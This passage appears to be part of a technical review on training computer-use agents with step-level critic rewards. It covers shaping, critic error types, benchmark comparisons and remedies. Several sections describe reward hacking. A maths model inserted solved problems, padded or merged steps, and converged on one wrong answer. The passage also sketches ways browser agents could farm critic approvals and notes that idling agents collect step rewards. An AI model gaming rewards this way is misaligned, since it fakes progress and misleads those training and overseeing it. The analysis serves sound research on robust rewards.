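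Another option is to make every reward zero or negative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a step reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. If the critic's scores are those probabilities, 30 idle steps earn a total of −15.3 and eight useful ones earn −0.84. This removes the incentive to idle but may encourage the agent to give up. An agent that stops on the first page, with a score of 0.5 for that action, earns −0.69, which is more than it would earn for the eight useful steps. A trainer would have to add a reward for success large enough to make finishing the task score higher than stopping early.

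*Stop Summation* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum. Here the minimum is 0.6 for idling and 0.9 for finishing. This removes the reward for length, but one wrongly low score can now set the score for the whole run, however well the agent did on the other steps.

The table compares several rules on the same two episodes. For the last row, suppose the estimated chance of success starts at 0.2, stays there while the agent idles, and reaches 0.9 just before the useful episode ends.

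| How the trainer uses the scores | 30 idle steps | 8 useful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 7.2 |
| Sum of logarithms | −15.3 | −0.84 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Each score minus the average of 0.9 and 0.6 | −0.15 per step | +0.15 per step |
| Change in the estimated chance of success | 0 | +0.7 |

### Three ways to stop paying for idle steps

Step-level GRPO, as in PRO-CUA, compares candidate actions on the same page, so it discourages idling whenever the group contains a better action, regardless of episode length. Like reranking, this training depends mainly on how the critic ranks the candidates, although the size of the gaps between scores can still affect the update. If every candidate is idle, the comparison can still reward the least bad one.

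**Potential-based shaping.** Here the trainer assigns each situation a number Φ, its potential, such as the share of the checklist that the agent has completed. The extra reward for a step is the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before the step, s′ the one after it and γ the discount. When the trainer adds up these rewards with the usual discounting, every potential between the first and the last cancels:

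Σₜ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the trainer also sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, including those that hit the step limit, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode began. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every strategy from a given start, so whichever strategy was best under the outcome reward is still best. With no discount and a starting potential of 0.2, the agent that completes the task gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the idle one gets 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. Individual steps still get useful feedback.

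Wang and colleagues' progress reward on WebArena-Lite has nearly this form, but an agent could still gain reward by ending on a page that the progress model overrates. The discount also has to appear inside the difference. Otherwise, an agent that moves from a potential of 0.2 to 0.5 and back gains 0.3 and then loses a discounted 0.3. With γ = 0.95, it is 0.015 ahead after each two-step loop, and it can keep repeating the loop.

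Shaping also needs an outcome reward, because by itself it gives every complete strategy from the same start the same total. The potential, Φ, has to score a situation, whereas most web critics score an action. A trainer could use a checklist critic to judge the page the agent has reached, but a yes/no verdict on each click can't simply replace Φ. Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only which strategy is best, and a bad potential can still slow learning so much that a limited training run never finds that strategy.

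A trainer can also reward each action's progress, Q(s, a) − V(s). An idle click that leaves the chance of success at 60% earns no reward, even if the agent repeats it 30 times. If the website responds predictably and the only outcome reward is an undiscounted one for success at the end, Q(s, a) equals the value of the next state. Progress is then the change in V from one step to the next, so rewarding it works like reward shaping with V as the potential.

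That result depends on consistent estimates. If one model estimates Q and another estimates V, their errors may not cancel from step to step. Suppose the estimate of progress is too high by 0.05 at every step. In the example from the table, the useful episode then earns 0.7 + 8 × 0.05 = 1.1, while 30 idle steps earn 1.5, so the agent again gets more reward by idling.

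## Random and systematic errors in the critic

A critic that overrates idling by the same amount at every step can teach an agent to idle. If a critic's errors are random, too high on one page and too low on the next, the agent has nothing consistent to learn from them. This distinction matters for the argument by He and colleagues that training tolerates a noisy critic better than reranking does, and a small model shows when that argument holds.

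### Two candidates and one critic

Suppose the policy proposes a good action with probability 0.9 on every page. The agent draws two candidates independently, and the critic compares them. Both are good 81% of the time and both are bad 1% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, the critic has a real choice to make, and it puts the good action first with probability q. The agent therefore executes a good action with probability

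0.81 + 0.18q

In training, the update makes the action that the critic puts first more probable and the other one less probable. Only mixed pairs matter, since two good actions or two bad ones cancel out. If p is the current probability of a good action, the average push on p is proportional to

2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

This is positive when q is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so a long enough run without a KL penalty takes p towards 1 or 0. The table shows the chance of ten good actions in a row, which is 35% for the policy alone.

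| q | Good action per step, reranking | Ten good steps, reranking | Ten good steps, long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.990 | 90% | near 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 75% | near 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.918 | 43% | near 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 35% | no consistent change |
| 0.3 | 0.864 | 23% | near 0% |

Random errors do less harm when the critic is used in training than when it reranks actions at run time. A critic with q = 0.6 is wrong in four comparisons out of ten, so reranking with it helps little. But the majority of 101 such comparisons is right about 98% of the time, and a training run combines thousands of comparisons.

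Reranking can average out some errors too, if the critic judges each action several times. Zhang and colleagues found that WebArbiter's accuracy rose as they sampled more judgments, especially when it had to pick one action out of five. Repeated sampling only removes errors that vary between judgments. Training also combines judgments from different pages, so it can average out a mistake that the critic always makes on one page but not on similar ones.

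### When the critic is always wrong on some pages

Now take a critic that is right 90% of the time overall, but makes all its mistakes on the same 10% of pages, where it never puts the good action first.

Reranking does as well as before. If each page of a ten-step task has a one-in-ten chance of being bad, and the agent picks a good action with probability 0.81 on bad pages and 0.99 on the others, the average probability is 0.972 per step. The agent therefore still succeeds 75% of the time.

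Training does far worse because it makes the good action certain on most pages and removes it on the rest. The agent then succeeds only on tasks that contain none of those remaining pages. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, which is no better than the untrained agent's success rate. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy doesn't distinguish this critic from one with random errors.

Reranking holds up because the agent has few candidates. With two, the critic can raise the chance of a bad action on a bad page from 10% to at most 19%. With five, the chance of a good action on such a page falls to 59%, and ten-step success falls to 66%. With 20, they fall to 12% and 40%. A weak policy has less protection. If it proposes a good action only 30% of the time, a critic that is always wrong cuts the chance of choosing a good action to 9% with two candidates.

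A KL penalty limits the damage in training. Suppose good actions get an average mark of q and bad ones 1 − q. The best policy under a penalty of strength λ then has odds of 9 × exp((2q − 1)/λ) in favour of the good action, where 9 is the starting odds. Here is the chance of ten good steps for both kinds of critic, each 90% accurate:

| Use of the critic | Random errors | Always wrong on one page in ten |
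|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Reranking two candidates | 75% | 75% |
| Training, λ = 1 | 61% | 55% |
| Training, λ = 0.5 | 80% | 55% |
| Training, λ = 0.25 | 96% | 40% |
| Training, no penalty | near 100% | 35% |

The penalty only limits the agent's progress when the critic's errors are random. It helps when they are systematic, but even the best λ, about 0.7, gives only 57%. A trainer who doesn't know which kind of errors the critic makes can't choose λ well from its accuracy alone. Stopping training early is a similar compromise.

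The model is unrealistic in several ways. Real samples from one policy resemble each other, so fewer than 18% of pairs are mixed. Agents can often recover from a bad click. The model also treats each kind of page separately, whereas a real policy uses the same weights everywhere. What the policy learns on the other nine kinds of page might carry over to the tenth and outweigh the critic's mistakes there, or the bad behavior learned on the tenth might spread to the others.

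### Mistakes that critics repeat

Kim and colleagues list the three most frequent kinds of error that Web-Shepherd made, without saying how often each occurred. All three look systematic.

The first error is misjudging what an action will do. In the paper's example, the critic gave scrolling a low score, although the next screen would have shown the information the agent needed. In reranking, this error makes the agent miss one useful scroll. If the critic undervalues scrolling in general, training on its scores would teach the agent to scroll less everywhere, including on pages where the answer is always further down.

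The second is misreading the current page, often because the critic overlooks what earlier actions have already done. The agent then repeats actions unnecessarily, for instance by setting the price limit again.

The third error is inventing checklist items, such as a filter on a website that has none. This error lasts for the whole task because the critic uses the same checklist at every step. Averaging five judgments doesn't remove it, since all five depend on that checklist. If none of the candidates is related to the imaginary filter, the item adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect reranking. But it can distort the ranking when one candidate looks like an attempt to find the filter.

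WebArbiter, which has no checklist, makes other mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe two that recurred while it reranked actions on GitLab. In one, the agent had to open a to-do list and could either click the link or hover over it. The critic chose hovering as the safer option, although it did nothing on that page. The page's text outline doesn't show what hovering does, so the critic had to choose without that information.

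In the other case, the agent had to set a status message. One candidate had a convincing explanation about the "Set status" option but the wrong element number. The critic preferred it anyway, relying on the explanation rather than the page, even though one of the criteria it had written was to check that the element was correct. This mistake is worrying for training because the agent writes the explanations and could learn to make them more convincing without clicking more accurately.

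Critics probably make many of their errors because they misjudge what an action will do, since they rank actions better when they also see a prediction of the resulting page. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reports that such predictions raised the ranking accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 42.8% to 54.7% without further training of the model. But predictions can also mislead a critic. With descriptions from an older world model, the same critic ranked 73.1% of pairs correctly on Mind2Web instead of 77.8%.

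### Whether mistakes bunch together

WebPRMBench, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 1,150 recorded steps, gives some indirect evidence about random and systematic errors. The correct actions come from successful runs that annotators checked for detours, and each is paired with four bad alternatives that other models proposed. The benchmark measures how often a critic prefers the correct action to a single alternative, and how often to all four.

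| Critic | Correct against one alternative | Correct against all four | Expected if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.1% | 65.5% | 45.5% |
| WebArbiter, 7 billion parameters | 89.2% | 74.6% | 63.3% |

The last column is the first raised to the fourth power, which is how often a critic would get all four comparisons right if its mistakes were independent. Both critics got all four right much more often than that, so their mistakes must cluster on particular pages. On pages where GPT-5 made a mistake, it got about two of the four comparisons wrong on average.

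This doesn't prove that the critics are systematically wrong. On a hard page, a critic's judgments may be random, with q near 0.5, and the agent would then on average learn nothing from the page. Training makes the agent worse where q is below 0.5, and finding such pages would require repeated judgments of the same comparison.

Web-Shepherd needs a different test because it gives each action one score, and that score is used in all four comparisons. On WorkArena, which covers workplace software, its smaller version preferred the correct action in 50.0% of pairs and ranked it first 21.2% of the time. The critic had learned from consumer websites, and on this unfamiliar software it did no better than random scores, which would give 50% and 20%.

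The critic's mistakes don't seem to cluster by task. On Kim and colleagues' earlier benchmark of 776 steps, the larger Web-Shepherd ranked the correct action first on 86.1% of steps. The published percentages suggest that the benchmark has 220 tasks, averaging 3.5 steps each. The critic was right at every step in about 61% of those tasks, close to the 59% or so expected if its mistakes were independent.

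### Asking the same critic twice

*CUARewardBench* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent team at Tencent, offers more direct evidence, although it covers desktop software and only 48 of its 346 labelled actions come from Chrome. To make the benchmark difficult, annotators chose 182 good actions that weren't obvious and 164 bad ones that looked reasonable.

GLM-4.5V, an open model with 106 billion parameters, was the most accurate single critic, judging 67.9% of the actions correctly. It passed 89.0% of the good actions but also 55.5% of the bad ones. With a stricter prompt that showed it the whole run, including later steps, it passed 66.1% of the good actions and 32.3% of the bad ones.

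For a yes/no critic with independent mistakes and random tie-breaking, q is the average of the share of good actions it passes and the share of bad actions it rejects. This average is 0.67 with either prompt, so the stricter prompt changed the balance between the two kinds of mistake but wouldn't have made the critic better at ranking. In the two-candidate model, a q of 0.67 raises ten-step success from 35% to just under 50%.

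The team also ran the stricter prompt twice and combined the answers in two different ways. From the results one can work out how often the two runs agreed:

| Two verdicts on each bad action | Observed | Expected if each verdict were random |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both times | 24% | 10% |
| Passed once | 18% | 44% |
| Failed both times | 58% | 46% |

When the critic passed a bad action in one run, it passed it in the other about 70% of the time, and when it failed a good action, it failed it again more than 80% of the time. So running the critic again would not have corrected most of its mistakes on these steps. These figures don't show how the mistakes would affect training, because a mistake that recurs on one step may not recur on similar steps elsewhere.

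Agreement between different critics and prompts is more informative. The team ran GLM-4.5V with both prompts, added a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and accepted a verdict only when all three results agreed. They agreed on about 45% of the steps, and the shared verdict was right on 83% of those. The remaining steps can be left out of training, but an agent that reranks actions has to act on every page, so it could fall back on the policy's first choice when the critics disagree. The team hasn't tested the method in training and warns that it might discard the most useful examples.

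Finding all the bad steps in a complete run is also difficult. Wan and colleagues labelled all 5,634 steps in 278 runs, which came from several platforms and were chosen because their outcomes were hard to judge. About 500 of the steps were errors. The best judge found 43.0% of them, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were errors.

### Evidence many steps away

Some mistakes happen because the critic doesn't see the evidence it needs. *StainFlow* (Hao, Hao et al., 2026) introduces a critic that tracks important items, such as a product or a price, through a finished run. To judge a step, it collects the other steps at which those items were clearly visible or changed. The first and last of these were on average more than 7.6 steps apart on websites, and usually more than ten steps apart on other platforms. By comparison, a critic that sees only one step on either side of the one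 it is judging covers a span of two.

These figures describe the evidence the method collects, and a judge may not need all of it. By default, the method includes a step if how strongly it registers an item changes at all, so some of the evidence is probably irrelevant. When Hao and colleagues replaced the collected evidence with one step on either side and trained a phone agent on the resulting rewards, the agent completed 67 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks instead of 70. This difference could easily be chance.

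Giving the critic every screenshot isn't a simple fix. Wan and colleagues tested judges that evaluate whole runs, always showing them the decisive screenshot. Adding more screenshots from the same run made the verdicts worse, while adding the same amount of meaningless images didn't.

Some of the steps that StainFlow collects come after the one it is judging. These aren't available to a critic that chooses the next action, but they are available in training if scoring waits until the run is over. This could remove some systematic errors from training, such as the low score for a scroll that turns out to reveal the answer. However, the later steps may not help. With its stricter prompt, GLM-4.5V had an overall accuracy of 66.9% when given the later steps and 67.9% without them.

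### What better labels achieved

To test how much a critic's accuracy matters, Chen and colleagues trained three critics for phone agents on labels from different sources, then used each to choose among three candidate actions at every step on AndroidWorld.

| Source of labels | Accuracy of labels | Accuracy of critic | Success with reranking | Tasks out of 116 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | | | 32.8% | 38 |
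| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% | 39 |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% | 40 |
| People | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% | 42 |

Success rose with accuracy, as expected. But the best and worst critics differed by only three tasks, and three equally good critics would finish in this order by chance one time in six. These results don't support Chen and colleagues' description of the effect as significant.

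The gains are also far smaller than the two-candidate model predicts. If the accuracies in the table were values of q, ten-step success would rise from 35% without a critic to 70% with the worst one and 82% with the best. One likely reason is that the policy's three proposals often contain the same mistake. The critic may also be least accurate on the screens where its choice matters most. The model overstates how much reranking with a good critic helps, so its figures are best used to compare kinds of error.

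The first critic's accuracy suggests that it learned GPT-4o's systematic errors. GPT-4o's basic labels were about 86% accurate, and the critic trained on them scored 86.3%. If GPT-4o's mistakes had been random, training on thousands of labels should have averaged many of them out and produced a critic more accurate than its labels. However, the estimate of label accuracy comes from only 100 examples, so it could be off by several points. An agent trained on this critic's rewards could learn the same errors.

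Nobody seems to have published a matching series for training. Chen and colleagues used only the critic with human labels as a reward, so it's unknown whether an agent trained with the weaker critics would have failed two or three more tasks, as in reranking, or many more.

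## Whether critic rewards improve on outcome rewards, and whether agents exploit them

Training on a critic's scores usually improves an agent, and so does reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, which needs no step critic. A critic reward is therefore worth the extra work only if it beats an outcome reward. In Chen and colleagues' phone experiments it did so by four tasks out of 116, which could easily be chance. Several papers from 2026 make the same comparison with other critics.

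### Step scores from GPT-4o

In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train phone agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters on AndroidWorld. They rewarded one version of each agent according to AndroidWorld's success check and a second according to GPT-4o's score for every step. The second version apparently received the outcome reward too, since the paper gives the step scores a weight of 0.3. They rewarded a third version for reaching milestones.

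The team also tested the agents on MobileMiniWob++, which was not used in training. It is a set of 92 short web-page exercises inside a single phone app. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Reward | 3B, AndroidWorld | 3B, MobileMiniWob++ | 7B, AndroidWorld | 7B, MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.1 | 52.1 | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| Outcome | 26.7 | 55.6 | 39.7 | 51.1 |
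| GPT-4o's step scores | 27.5 | 54.3 | 36.2 | 58.8 |
| Milestones | 31.0 | 57.6 | 44.0 | 61.1 |

On AndroidWorld, the small agent gained 9.4 points when trained on step scores and 8.6 when trained on outcomes, a difference of one task. The larger agent gained 3.4 points with step scores and 6.9 with outcomes, a difference of four tasks. On MobileMiniWob++, the order reversed for both agents. The small agent completed about one more task with outcome training than with step scores, while the larger agent completed seven more with step scores. Outcome training made the larger agent worse than it was before training.

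In total, the agents trained on step scores completed about three more tasks out of 416. Each comparison has a standard error of six or seven percentage points, so these results don't show whether GPT-4o's step scores helped or hurt.

Zheng and colleagues also split the larger agent's results by task difficulty. Training on outcome rewards lowered its success rate on hard tasks from 14.3% to 9.5%, and they suggest that sparse rewards can damage a model's existing knowledge. But the percentages fit a set of 21 hard tasks, so the drop was from three successes to two. The breakdown also doesn't match the main table. It implies 42 total successes after training on outcome rewards and 40 after training on step scores, while the table lists 46 and 42.

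Their test on WebShop, a simulated shop, is closer to browsing. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent did better with step scores than with outcomes under three training algorithms, by 1.7, 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had about 128 tasks, so the differences are two, two and four tasks. Changing the algorithm had a much larger effect. With outcome reward alone, replacing GRPO with a later variant called DAPO raised success from 50.0% to 71.9%.

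### Rewards for milestones

The milestone method, ADMIRE, did better than either alternative in all four columns of the table. It works like this:

1. GPT-4o reads a successful run and lists its key steps, such as clicking the search button.
2. In later runs, a small text model compares the description of each action with the next milestone on the list. If the similarity is above 0.75, the step earns that similarity as a reward, and the program moves on to the next milestone.
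3. When the agent finds a better route, GPT-4o updates the list.

The rewards differ between successful and failed runs. Suppose the camera task has four milestones and the milestone reward has a weight of 0.3. In a successful run, every step earns 1 for the outcome, and a step that matches a milestone with similarity 0.9 earns another 0.3 × 0.9, for a total of 1.27. In a failed run that reached three milestones, every step earns 0.3 × 3/4, or 0.225, and a matching step earns 0.36 in total. No step in a failed run can earn more than 0.45, which is less than the minimum of 1 for a step in a successful run.

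This lets the agent learn from failed attempts, but it assigns credit crudely. If the agent reaches three milestones and then mistakenly puts a camera bag in the basket, that click gets the same 0.225 reward as most of the useful clicks.

Both agents completed five more AndroidWorld tasks when trained with ADMIRE than with outcome reward (36 against 31, and 51 against 46). Zheng and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant, but that may refer to the comparison with the untrained agents, because a five-task gap between two single runs is within the range expected by chance. The consistency of the gains across both agents and both benchmarks is more persuasive.

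With fixed milestones written by people, the agents completed 33 and 48 tasks, three fewer each time than with the updated list. In a case study of one note-taking task, the agent kept reaching the first two fixed milestones but rarely the later ones, because it had found a different route. Removing the partial credit for failed runs reduced performance more than any other change the team tested.

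### Evidence gathered across the episode

Hao and colleagues compared several kinds of step reward on AndroidWorld, using the same 8-billion-parameter policy for each. The training tasks came from the same templates as the test tasks, with different details filled in. Most methods used a separate model to judge the steps, and the team tried judges with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

| Step reward added to the outcome reward | Success, 9B judge | Success, 27B judge |
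|---|---|---|
| Milestones (ADMIRE) | 56.90% (66 tasks) | 57.76% (67) |
| Milestones checked by several prompts (OS-Themis) | 58.62% (68) | 60.34% (70) |
| Evidence from the whole episode (StainFlow) | 60.34% (70) | 62.28% (about 72) |

The untrained agent completed 56 of the 116 tasks (48.28%), and training with outcome reward alone raised this to 63 (54.31%). Adding scores from GUI-Critic-R1, a step critic that looks only at the current screen and action, raised it to 65 (56.03%). The best figure, 62.28%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks and may be a misprint for 62.07% (72 tasks).

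Every step reward did better than outcome rewards alone, and the methods that used more evidence did best. But all of them were compared with the same outcome-only training run, so if that run scored low by chance, every method's gain is overstated. StainFlow's lead of seven to nine tasks is only a little over one standard error.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ADMIRE, because Hao and colleagues gave milestone steps a reward of 1 and all other steps 0. This omits partial credit for failed runs, which had mattered most in the original experiments.

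When the 9B model judged each step only from its immediate surroundings, without tracking the task's key items, the agent completed 66 tasks instead of 70. That difference could also be due to chance.

### How outcome and step rewards combine

Hao and colleagues calculate two advantages and add them:

Aₜ = (R − μ_R)/σ_R + η(rₜ − μ_P)/σ_P

R is the outcome of the episode, and rₜ is the score of step t. Each μ is an average and each σ is a standard deviation over the group of episodes. The weight η is 0.5.

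Suppose two of eight attempts at the camera task succeed. The average outcome is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every step in a successful episode starts with +1.73 and every step in a failed one with −0.58. A step that scores two standard deviations above average gets another +1. In a failed episode, this raises the step from −0.58 to +0.42, so the agent can learn a good action from that episode. A bad step in a successful episode is harder to correct, because its score would have to be about 3.5 standard deviations below average before training discouraged it.

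If all eight attempts fail, the first term is zero and only the step scores remain, so the critic's mistakes have the most influence in this case. Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse, because it scales even tiny differences between scores up to the size of large ones.

Hao and colleagues tried setting the weight η to 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and 0.5 worked best. They chose this value using the same benchmark on which they report results. This slightly favours their method over outcome reward, which has no such weight to tune.

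A second weight sets the balance between two parts of the step score. By default, 40% of the score depends on whether the task's key items are visible on the screen and 60% on whether the step achieved something new. Raising the visibility share to 80% increased the average step score in failed episodes from 0.41 to 0.61 and reduced the number of completed tasks from 70 to 66. Failed episodes can score well on visibility because an agent can keep the camera it is supposed to buy on the screen without getting any closer to buying it.

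Shang and colleagues used the same formula, with the same weight of 0.5, to train an agent on desktop software. They trained and tested it on a spreadsheet and a presentation program as well as the Chrome tasks. Across all three applications, average success over three test runs was 22.6% before training, 30.4% with outcome reward, and 34.5% with outcome reward plus their step scores. The set has about 140 tasks, so the step scores added about six successes. Scores from SeekJudge, the critic of Wan and colleagues, raised success only one percentage point above outcome reward alone. Averaging three test runs reduces the noise from testing, but a second training run could still give a different result.

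The results favour adding step scores to an outcome reward, particularly when the scores take into account what happened later in the episode. The advantage is usually two to nine tasks out of 92 to 140, and GPT-4o's scores gave no consistent advantage.

### How far outcomes alone can go

*OpenWebRL* trains browser agents on live websites without a step critic. A judge decides whether the whole episode succeeded, and every step gets the same credit. The table shows the percentage of tasks that its 4-billion-parameter agent completed at each stage. DeepShop is a set of shopping tasks, each with several requirements.

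| Stage | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| After imitating 412 successful runs | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| After training on outcomes | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 |

Outcome training added 60 successes on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, a gain of about five standard errors. The evidence for this gain is much stronger than the evidence from any of the above comparisons between outcome and step rewards.

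The average episode on Online-Mind2Web fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9 over 80 rounds of training, even though every step received equal credit, including pointless detours. The outcome reward probably discourages detours indirectly, because an agent that takes them is more likely to run out of steps and earn nothing.

An agent learns nothing from outcome rewards on tasks it never completes, but imitation seems to solve much of this problem. Reinforcement learning raised success on the hard tasks of Online-Mind2Web by 22.3 points when the team trained the agent by imitation first, but by only 2.3 points when they skipped that stage. A developer with a weak agent might therefore do better to collect a few hundred good runs for it to imitate than to build a step critic.

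Other parts of the design also mattered. Removing the short text message describing what the agent's last action did lowered success on Online-Mind2Web by 8.0 points, and removing the agent's earlier reasoning from its context lowered it by 23.7 points.

These results show that large gains don't require a step critic, and that a weak outcome baseline can make a critic look better than it is. A critic might still help such a system, but the team didn't try adding one.

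### Exploitation that researchers have measured

An agent exploits its reward when it learns to score well without doing the task better. The clearest sign is a training reward that keeps rising while success on an independent test stalls or falls. Frequent mistakes by the critic are not enough to show that an agent has learned to exploit them.

In *OpenWebRL*'s tests on live websites, an untrained 8B judge gave rising rewards to an agent that was falling behind. The judge scored whole episodes rather than individual steps, so outcome rewards are safe from exploitation only if the success check is reliable.

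The most detailed examples of models exploiting step critics come from mathematics. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained critics to check solutions step by step, used them to reward a 7-billion-parameter model, and saw three kinds of exploitation.

The first was adding an unrelated problem that the model had already solved. The critic judged the added problem instead of the assigned one and gave full marks. Training rewards reached their maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

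The second was padding. In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the critic marked correct, and the other 60% was the critic's final verdict. A failed solution with three correct steps and two wrong ones gets 0.4 × 3/5 = 0.24. If the model splits the three correct steps into 18 trivial ones, the reward rises to 0.4 × 18/20 = 0.36, even though the two mistakes and the wrong answer are unchanged.

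The third was merging the whole solution into one step. The model learned to do this under another version that divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so each step in a correct five-step solution earned 0.2, while a correct one-step solution earned 1.0.

Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers. For the first 150 training steps, this worked about as well as rewarding it for matching the correct answers. Performance then collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

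Browser agents could do similar things. If the reward is the share of actions that the critic approves, an agent could type "400" one digit at a time and collect three approvals instead of one. If the reward falls with the number of steps, an agent that can send several commands at once could combine them into one step. These are guesses based on the mathematics results, and no browser experiment discussed here has recorded either behaviour.

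The closest example in an agent is the video-editing agent described earlier, which kept collecting step rewards for gathering evidence and often didn't finish the task.

### Warnings without measurements

Zheng and colleagues describe step rewards as vulnerable to reward hacking and present milestones as a solution, but they don't measure hacking in their own experiments. On AndroidWorld, their larger agent gained less from GPT-4o's step scores than from outcome rewards. Exploitation of the scores, ordinary mistakes by GPT-4o, or chance could explain the difference.

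The reward curves of Hao and colleagues give some evidence against reward hacking, at least in short runs. Over 70 training steps, the average score from GUI-Critic-R1 stayed mostly between 0.4 and 0.5. If the agent had learned to fool the critic, that score should have risen. StainFlow's average score rose from about 0.5 to 0.65, but the agent also completed more tasks.

The web experiment stopped after 70 training steps, so it can't rule out a problem that appears later. The majority-vote reward in mathematics looked fine for twice as many steps before it failed, although steps in the two experiments aren't equivalent.

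Exploitation doesn't rule out using critics as rewards. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the model trained with the best critic averaged 47.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training against the correct answers. This critic wrote out its reasoning, and its final verdict on the solution was the model's reward.

A critic that gave marks without reasoning was slightly better at finding errors in existing solutions than one that reasoned. Its F1 score, which here combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, was 67.5 against 65.7. But the model trained with it averaged 44.1%, less than the model trained with the reasoning critic.

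### Keeping the outcome in the reward

The most common remedy is to combine step scores with an outcome reward, as most of the agents above do. An agent that collects step rewards but fails the task then earns less than one that succeeds. This only works if the outcome reward is large enough and the success check is reliable. *OpenWebRL* trained a judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts, and this judge led to no such exploitation. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new runs.

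Outcome rewards can't distinguish between the attempts in a group when all of them fail. A trainer who keeps such groups has to rely on the critic for the tasks that are hardest for the agent.

Some trainers reduce the weight of step rewards over time, so that the critic guides the agent while successes are rare and the outcome reward counts for more later. In ADMIRE, the weight starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per epoch, so it is about 0.11 after 100 epochs. When Zheng and colleagues kept the weight constant, performance didn't fall, and on MobileMiniWob++ it rose slightly, from 61.1% to 62.0%. They conclude that the milestones stayed useful throughout training.

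A simpler reason may be that ADMIRE adds the milestone and outcome rewards before dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group fails, the outcome contributes nothing, and lowering the milestone weight shrinks the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor. Without formatting penalties, the advantages are therefore the same whether the weight is 0.3 or 0.03. Decaying the weight then has no effect in the groups where the agent depends most on the milestones. Hao and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the weight after the division.

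### Limiting what a step can earn

Guo and colleagues' OpAgent uses its step critic only to decide on penalties, so an agent that fools the critic can avoid a penalty but not earn a reward. An overly strict critic is more of a problem, because penalties can teach an agent to stop early.

Milestones also limit the reward by counting each achievement only once. ADMIRE moves on to the next milestone after a match, so clicking the search button again earns no second bonus. In StainFlow, a step counts as new progress only if it establishes something that earlier steps hadn't.

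How well this works depends on what counts as evidence. ADMIRE compares text descriptions and doesn't check whether the phone changed. On 500 hand-labelled pairs, its matches were right 81.3% of the time, but if the agent writes the descriptions, it could learn to write ones that match. StainFlow relies on screenshots and instructs its judge not to treat an agent's claim of success as proof. That should help prevent the kind of mistake WebArbiter made when it accepted a convincing explanation for a click on the wrong element.

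Shang and colleagues calculate each step's reward by multiplying a score for the action by a score for the subgoal it belongs to. If the agent correctly sets a filter that the task doesn't need, the action might score 0.8 and the subgoal 0.2, so the step earns 0.16, whereas averaging the scores would give it 0.5. Multiplying makes it harder for the agent to earn rewards by correctly carrying out steps that don't help with the task.

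Format rules can block specific tricks. Rahman and colleagues gave no reward to a solution with more than one final answer or with any text after the final answer, which stopped the model from adding solved problems. Such rules are easy to apply and reliable, but someone has to notice the trick first.

### Checking the website's own records

The strictest form of verification ignores what the agent writes and what the page shows, and looks at the website's database. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 artificial websites, including shops and banks, and wrote checks for intermediate progress on each task. For the camera, these might test whether the agent has opened the results page, whether the price field contains 400, and whether the basket contains the right item. The reward for a step is

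r = C + α(Ψ′ − Ψ) − γε − η

C is 1 if the task is now complete and 0 otherwise. Ψ and Ψ′ are the weighted shares of checks that the agent passes before and after the step, ε is 1 if the website rejected an invalid change, and η is a small penalty for every step. The constants α and γ weight progress and rejected changes, respectively.

This is close to potential-based shaping, but the progress term leaves out the discount, so with α = 1 the two-step loop described earlier would again earn 0.015. A penalty of 0.01 per step would subtract about 0.02 over the loop, so its net reward would be negative.

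On websites that weren't used in training, a small agent succeeded on 58.7% of tasks when trained with these rewards and 42.6% when rewarded only for completing the task, averaged over three training runs. The 16-point gain is larger than any gain from adding step scores to outcome rewards in the phone and desktop experiments. But the agent had fewer than 10 million parameters, and a stronger one that completes more tasks unaided might benefit less.

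The reward is reliable only if the website works correctly. Before the team repaired the generated sites, only 48.6% of the tasks were possible, so even a perfect agent would have received no reward on the rest. When the team removed the check on changes to the database, invalid changes rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the agent's success rate fell to 48.1%.

A trainer can check the database records only on websites they control. On someone else's shop, they have to go back to judging screenshots and text.

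## Cost, irreversible actions and training on the results of search

Even with an accurate critic, reranking means paying for extra proposals and critic calls on every task. Training puts most of the cost up front, and the finished agent then needs only one proposal per step. Which is cheaper depends on how many tasks the agent handles.

### What each use costs

Kim and colleagues estimate that tree search with GPT-4o on WebArena's 812 tasks costs about $14,000, or $17 per task. Much of that is probably spent on judging pages, since a search like Koh and colleagues' uses GPT-4o to judge each page 20 times.

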